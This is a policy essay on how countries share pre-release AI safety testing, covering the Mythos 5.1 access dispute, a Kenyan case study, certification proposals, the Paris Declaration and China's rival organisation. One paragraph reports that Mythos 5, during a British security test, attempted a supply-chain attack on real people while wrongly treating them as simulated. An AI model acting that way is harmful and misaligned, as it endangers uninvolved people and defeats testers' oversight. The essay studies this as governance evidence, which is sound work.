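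The British institute tested Fable 5 before launch. Anthropic wrote in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) that the institute, the US government and others had spent thousands of hours attacking the model's safeguards without finding a universal method for defeating them. It added that American officials had given it only verbal evidence of a much narrower flaw. Anthropic is a party to the dispute, but on either side's account, the British testing did not settle the question for the US government.

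On 1 September Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 without letting the British institute test it first, though comparable American organisations did get access, according to a Financial Times story summarised in The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*. No developer had withheld a major model from the institute before. OpenAI did let the institute test GPT-6 Astra before its release that month. On 25 September Kelly (2026) relayed reports in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* that neither company would give the institute its next models. On 12 October the British AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, announced that access before release would continue. Stan (2026) attributes the interruption in access to a White House hold in *UK to keep testing OpenAI and Anthropic models before release*, but it is unclear whether the same hold explains Anthropic's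 decision on Mythos 5.1.

Observers drew different conclusions from the September episode. Keegan McBride of the Tony Blair Institute called any British AI strategy that relies on the institute for more than two years "unserious", because Washington increasingly treats its lead in AI as a security asset. The campaigner Ed Newton-Rex argued that governments should make independent testing compulsory. Both could be right, since a British law could require testing before a model is sold in Britain but could not make an American company sell there.

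The older networks help to explain why voluntary access is fragile. Merging companies sign waivers to get their deal approved, but a developer does not need British approval to launch a model, so it gains less by cooperating. Compulsion has a drawback too. RUSI reports that developers are reluctant to open their models to the EU's AI Office because it is a regulator. There is also no agreement on how much access is enough. The EU's code of practice asks for "appropriate access" without defining it, and a June 2026 presidential order gives the American government voluntary early access to the most capable models under a classified threshold.

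### Secrecy and speed

Bank supervisors and competition authorities can usually share confidential information with a counterpart abroad if a statute allows it or the firm consents. AI institutes also hold information, such as a reliable jailbreak, that would be dangerous in the wrong hands even if the developer waived confidentiality. The older networks' rule that an agency must be able to protect what it receives therefore applies even more strictly to AI institutes, and the smallest will find it hardest to meet.

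Institutes can still publish a great deal. During a British security test in July 2026, Mythos 5 attempted a supply-chain attack (an attack through software its victims rely on) against real people unconnected to the test. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) replayed the situation in simulations and published the results in October in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*. The model often treated its targets as simulated, on invalid grounds, and it often attacked even in situations where, when asked directly, it said that doing so would harm real people. Even a government with no institute can read this paper, but it came out three months after the incident, when a newer version of the model had already been released.

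Banking is the poorest guide on speed. After almost nine years, the United States has still not finished its version of the last Basel III rules. Anthropic had a Mythos preview ready for testing in April 2026, was offering Mythos 5 by early June, and released Mythos 5.1 on 1 September. In those five months the AI institute network finished one guidance document. A long rulebook that governments copy into law could not keep up. The ICN's combination of general principles and separate manuals is easier to update, though the ICN itself has been slow to revise its manuals. The bigger problem for a country that relies on someone else's tests may be that each result goes out of date with the next version of the model.

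### What a poor state gains

Poorer countries adopted Basel standards largely to reassure investors and foreign regulators. An AI institute does not improve a country's reputation in the same way. Foreign investors do not ask whether Kenya follows the network's advice on prompting a model, and Kenya has no large AI developers that need a foreign regulator's trust. Angola adopted Basel rules for show. Kenya has less reason to do the same with the network's methods, but its finance ministry also has less reason to pay for an institute.

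The remaining benefits are the practical ones that the competition network offered: know-how, contacts and help with real cases. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes promised in its mission statement to help countries "at all stages of development" share the benefits of AI. A poor state would benefit most from an early warning about a model that its citizens or ministries already use, and such a warning depends on access, secrecy and speed together.

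### Kenya relying on a British evaluation

Suppose Kenya has set up the institute its national strategy mentions, and the health ministry wants to use a new American model to answer clinics' questions in Kiswahili. The British institute tested the model before release. The ministry asks the Kenyan institute whether it can rely on the British result. The table lists what the Kenyan institute would need to receive to answer.

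| What Kenya needs | Who can refuse | What Kenya could check itself |
|---|---|---|
| A British test of the model | The developer, the US government or Britain | Whether Britain has published a report |
| The exact version and safeguards tested | The developer or Britain | Whether the name and date match the product on sale |
| The questions and scoring method | Britain | Any public part, by running it again |
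| The scores and their uncertainty | The developer or Britain | The sample size, and whether the test included Kiswahili |
| Known ways around the safeguards | The developer or Britain | Only tricks that are already public |
| What the developer fixed afterwards | The developer | Whether the product now refuses similar requests |
| Continued use of the model | The developer or the US government | Nothing, though it can have another model ready |

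The developer could block six of the seven items, Britain five and the United States two. Britain's agreements with developers are mostly private, so the Kenyans might not know who had refused them. Relations between the two governments are good, and the British High Commissioner has publicly stressed their partnership on AI safety, according to The Standard's *Kenya moves towards AI policy*. But British goodwill would not help if the developer's contract forbade disclosure. Kenya also has little to appeal to in the network's founding text, the UK government's *Seoul Statement of Intent toward International Cooperation on AI Safety Science* (2024). Its signatories praised institutes for work on "commercially and publicly available" systems, which does not obviously cover a model still awaiting release.

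Even a full and honest British report could mislead the ministry. Britain may have tested an earlier version of the model, and it probably concentrated on hacking and weapons, so a clinic couldn't use the results to judge whether the model's medical advice is sound. The tests may also have been in English, and the network's multilingual exercise found that a model's protection against jailbreaks can be weak in Kiswahili.

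Kenya could check the language problem with little work once the model is on sale. Suppose the model responded acceptably to 85% of 300 harmful requests in English, according to the British report. Kenyan staff translate the same requests, send them to the model and judge 70% of the responses acceptable. The margin of error on the difference is about 7 points, so chance is very unlikely to explain the 15-point gap. Reading the responses would take 15 hours at three minutes each. A second reader should mark a sample, because Kenyan and British staff may disagree about what is acceptable. The developer would also have to tolerate an account that sends hundreds of harmful requests.

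Kenya can therefore borrow the British result on dangers that are the same everywhere, such as whether the model helps a hacker break into a computer, but should test for itself the dangers that depend on Kenyan languages, clinics and fraudsters. The ICN's local nexus practice follows a similar logic. If the local results are bad, Kenya cannot make the developer change the model, but the health ministry can refuse to buy it. That power is much weaker than the power to close a bank, but stronger than any the institute has.

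### Proposals modelled on other regimes

Several scholars have concluded that a network of institutes will not be enough, and have proposed stronger bodies based on existing ones. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho et al., 2023) proposes four. Three are a scientific commission like the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), a joint safety research project like the physics laboratory CERN, and a partnership to spread access to the technology, as the vaccine alliance Gavi does for vaccines. The fourth would set standards and could monitor whether states follow them, as bodies for aviation and nuclear energy do.

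*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager et al., 2023) proposes a way to enforce such monitoring. An international organisation would certify countries rather than companies, checking that each had adequate rules for AI and enforced them. Participating states would refuse imports whose supply chains involve AI from an uncertified country, and could also refuse to export specialised chips to it. Exclusion from trade would take the place of the legal authority that regulators have at home. The Financial Action Task Force, one of the paper's precedents, got countries to pass laws against money laundering this way.

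Certification would also bring back the incentive that Basel created and the AI network lacks, because states would want a certificate for its own sake. To get one, poor states might write AI rules without applying them effectively, as Ethiopia did with money laundering. The countries with the leading developers would be harder cases. The EU and the United States put up with poor grades from the Basel Committee for years, and an organisation that refused to certify the United States would need its members to stop buying American AI, which they are unlikely to agree to.

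Proposals made after the June 2026 order focus more on access. A paper presented by the University of Surrey recommends that governments negotiate access guarantees with one another instead of relying on commercial contracts. Such guarantees would address the American order directly, although a government could still break its promise in an emergency. The German Marshall Fund's *Frontier AI and Cybersecurity* calls for a transatlantic forum of governments and regulators. The forum would bring together the countries with the most at stake in the June dispute but leave out Kenya, Japan and Singapore, which lost access in the same way.

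Hatz and Andersson Lipcsey think access is the wrong goal. A country that only uses an American model has no say in how the company trains it or how fast development goes. They propose that mid-sized economies pool chips, energy, data and researchers to build advanced models together. Methods that let data centres in several countries train one model have improved quickly, but nobody has yet shown that the newest methods work at the scale of the largest models. Europe has about a tenth of the AI computing capacity of the United States. The partnership would also add another developer to the race, and Hatz and Andersson Lipcsey concede that it would not automatically be safer than the others. Kenya would have little to contribute and might well remain a customer.

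The UN held its first Global Dialogue on AI Governance in Geneva in July 2026, with 170 countries present. *We co-led the UN's dialogue on safe and secure AI* (Finlay 2026), co-written with Costa Rica's technology minister, Paula Bogantes Zamora, proposes a trust fund like the IPCC's to pay for poorer countries to take part. It also proposes that small groups of countries run joint regulatory sandboxes, in which firms test new products under regulators' supervision, following the example of a network of financial regulators. These ideas cost little and need no great power's consent. But the forums around the Basel Committee and the Financial Stability Board have shown that attending meetings does not bring influence over the rules, and a travel fund does not pay the salaries of people who test models.

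### The September call and Komaitis's reply

The most prominent proposal came from heads of government. *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026) appeared on 21 September 2026 with 22 signatories from 20 countries and the European Commission. The Finnish president and Norway's prime minister led it. Most signatories were European, but the presidents of Kenya and South Africa also signed. The signatories want companies to accept mandatory testing before release and give independent evaluators enough access, and they want governments to coordinate standards and share reports of serious incidents. They also ask UN members to explore a new international institution that could set standards, enable verification and convene states when models cross certain capability thresholds.

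Five of the AI institute network's ten members were among these first signatories: Australia, Canada, the EU, Kenya and Singapore. The United States, China, Britain, France, Japan and India had still not signed the next day, according to *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (Stanciuc, 2026). Others signed later, and the total had passed 30 countries by mid-October. Britain's prime minister, Andy Burnham, separately plans to broker an agreement during the country's G20 presidency. Mandatory testing mostly depends on the countries where the developers are, and neither the United States nor China signed at the start. The other governments could require tests before developers sell in their markets. That is a serious threat from the EU, which has a large market, and a much weaker one from Kenya alone.

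In *AI Governance Needs an Internet-Style Network, Not a Global Overseer* (2026), the internet governance specialist Konstantinos Komaitis accepts the demand for testing but doubts the need for a new institution. His model is internet security. After the Morris worm, a self-spreading program, disrupted the internet in 1988, countries and companies set up their own incident response teams. From 1990 a forum called FIRST connected these teams without a central authority running them all. Komaitis wants AI institutes to develop in the same way, close to where people use AI, since a researcher in Nairobi may notice a problem with a language or a public service that evaluators in Silicon Valley miss. Evaluations done in London and Nairobi should be comparable, so the institutes would need common standards, safe ways to share sensitive information, accreditation, and controlled access to models.

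The most important difference here between internet security and AI is access. A response team in Nairobi can inspect its own network because the machines are in Kenya, but the Nairobi evaluator, however well trained, cannot inspect an American company's closed model. Komaitis recognises that AI is far more concentrated and lists access among the system's needs, but does not explain who would make an unwilling company grant it. Accreditation, which resembles the securities regulators' entrance test, might reassure a company worried about leaks but would not persuade one that had nothing to gain. Drezner's account of the body that manages internet names also shows that the internet's own governance is less of a counterexample to great-power influence than it looks.

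The two positions overlap more than the title of Komaitis's article suggests. Both sides want testing before release and more expertise in poorer countries, but they disagree about who should verify compliance when a company or its government refuses. The securities regulators' memorandum is a compromise between the two, since it left legal powers with each country but checked them before a country could join. AI institutes could copy this without a global overseer, but their legislatures would have to act first.

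### The Paris Declaration

On 9 November 2026 President Macron brought together about 50 leaders, company heads and researchers, in Paris and by video. The Élysée published their declaration as the *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026), and the Government of the Netherlands published the same text as the *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026). It is the first of these statements to give the AI institute network a role by name. The signatories recognise that the network, NAAIMES, can help make evaluation methods and results "more comparable and accessible to countries across different regions".

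They also agree to publish their evaluation findings, except sensitive ones, in a standard format and to create a shared public repository. It could hold test tools, risk assessments, stress test results and red-teaming protocols. In the Kenyan case, the repository could supply the version, the method and the scores without anyone in Nairobi having to ask. The network's pilot showed that the same model can get different scores when institutes use different settings, so a repository that recorded only the scores would not explain the difference.

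The declaration names no host, budget or starting date for the repository, and each signatory can decide for itself what counts as sensitive. Developers promise to support independent evaluation "where appropriate" and consistent with existing arrangements. Those terms would have allowed Anthropic to withhold Mythos 5.1, as it did. Developers make a firmer promise to build in ways of shutting a model down, including during training. The declaration contains no shared limits on risk, and the French safety group CeSIA complained that it lacks teeth, according to *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026).

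The Dutch government lists nine governments as signatories: Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, Japan, the Netherlands, Norway, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom. Only four belong to the AI institute network, so six of the network's ten members did not sign a text that gives it work to do. The six include Kenya, which had backed the September call, and the United States, although its Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, joined the discussions. China did not sign either. Canada is the only network member on both this list and the list of the call's first signatories.

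Nine companies signed as well, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Mistral, while Google and Meta did not. In the older networks, banks lobby the Basel Committee and lawyers advise the ICN, but neither group signs the standards. In AI, a company's signature can matter more than a small government's, because the company decides who sees the model. It may also be easier to withdraw, since no regulator enforces it.

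### China's rival organisation

China is building a separate centre, the World AI Cooperation Organization, which it first proposed in 2025. On 3 November 2026 an official of its economic planning agency announced that 38 countries had joined as founding members and that work was under way to bring it into operation, according to a Chinese-language news report, IT之家's *我国正推动世界人工智能合作组织实体化运行进程* (2026). Another official, Wang Ruomeng, promised to support open-source AI, encourage countries to build systems suited to their own cultures and needs, and coordinate development strategies, governance rules and technical standards.

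The number comes from the Chinese government, and the report does not list the countries or what they have committed to. Thirty-eight is almost four times the AI institute network's membership, but joining may commit a country to very little. Still, China can offer models as well as the advice on testing that the network provides, because its best models are free to download, and this could matter to poorer states. Alibaba's Qwen is the most downloaded family of models on Hugging Face, a model-sharing site, and Huawei has been marketing the models of DeepSeek, another Chinese developer, to customers in Africa and Latin America, according to RUSI. The think tank expects American restrictions on access to push developing countries further toward Chinese models.

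Countries may be able to work with both centres. Singapore has helped to lead all three of the network's joint tests and is also building its national AI programme on Qwen. The American and Chinese governments are setting up a direct channel on AI safety. A small state that can plausibly turn to either side may get better terms. The June order also weakens the case for loyalty to Washington, because it cut off allies along with everyone else.

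A government loses more by choosing a side if the two sides write incompatible rules, as the great powers did for genetically modified food. A government that sells or buys AI in both markets might then need two sets of tests, and a team as small as Kenya's could not run both well. Governments would also have to choose if the United States gave access to its models only to countries that stayed out of China's organisation. There is no public sign of such a condition so far, but the June order showed that the legal means exist.

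The Chinese models are easier for a poor country to test. Anyone with enough computing power can download one, keep a copy that no foreign government can switch off, and rerun a test at any time. All the models the network has named in its joint tests so far are American or French. If the network tested a popular Chinese model in Kiswahili, Kenya could check the result without asking anyone's permission.
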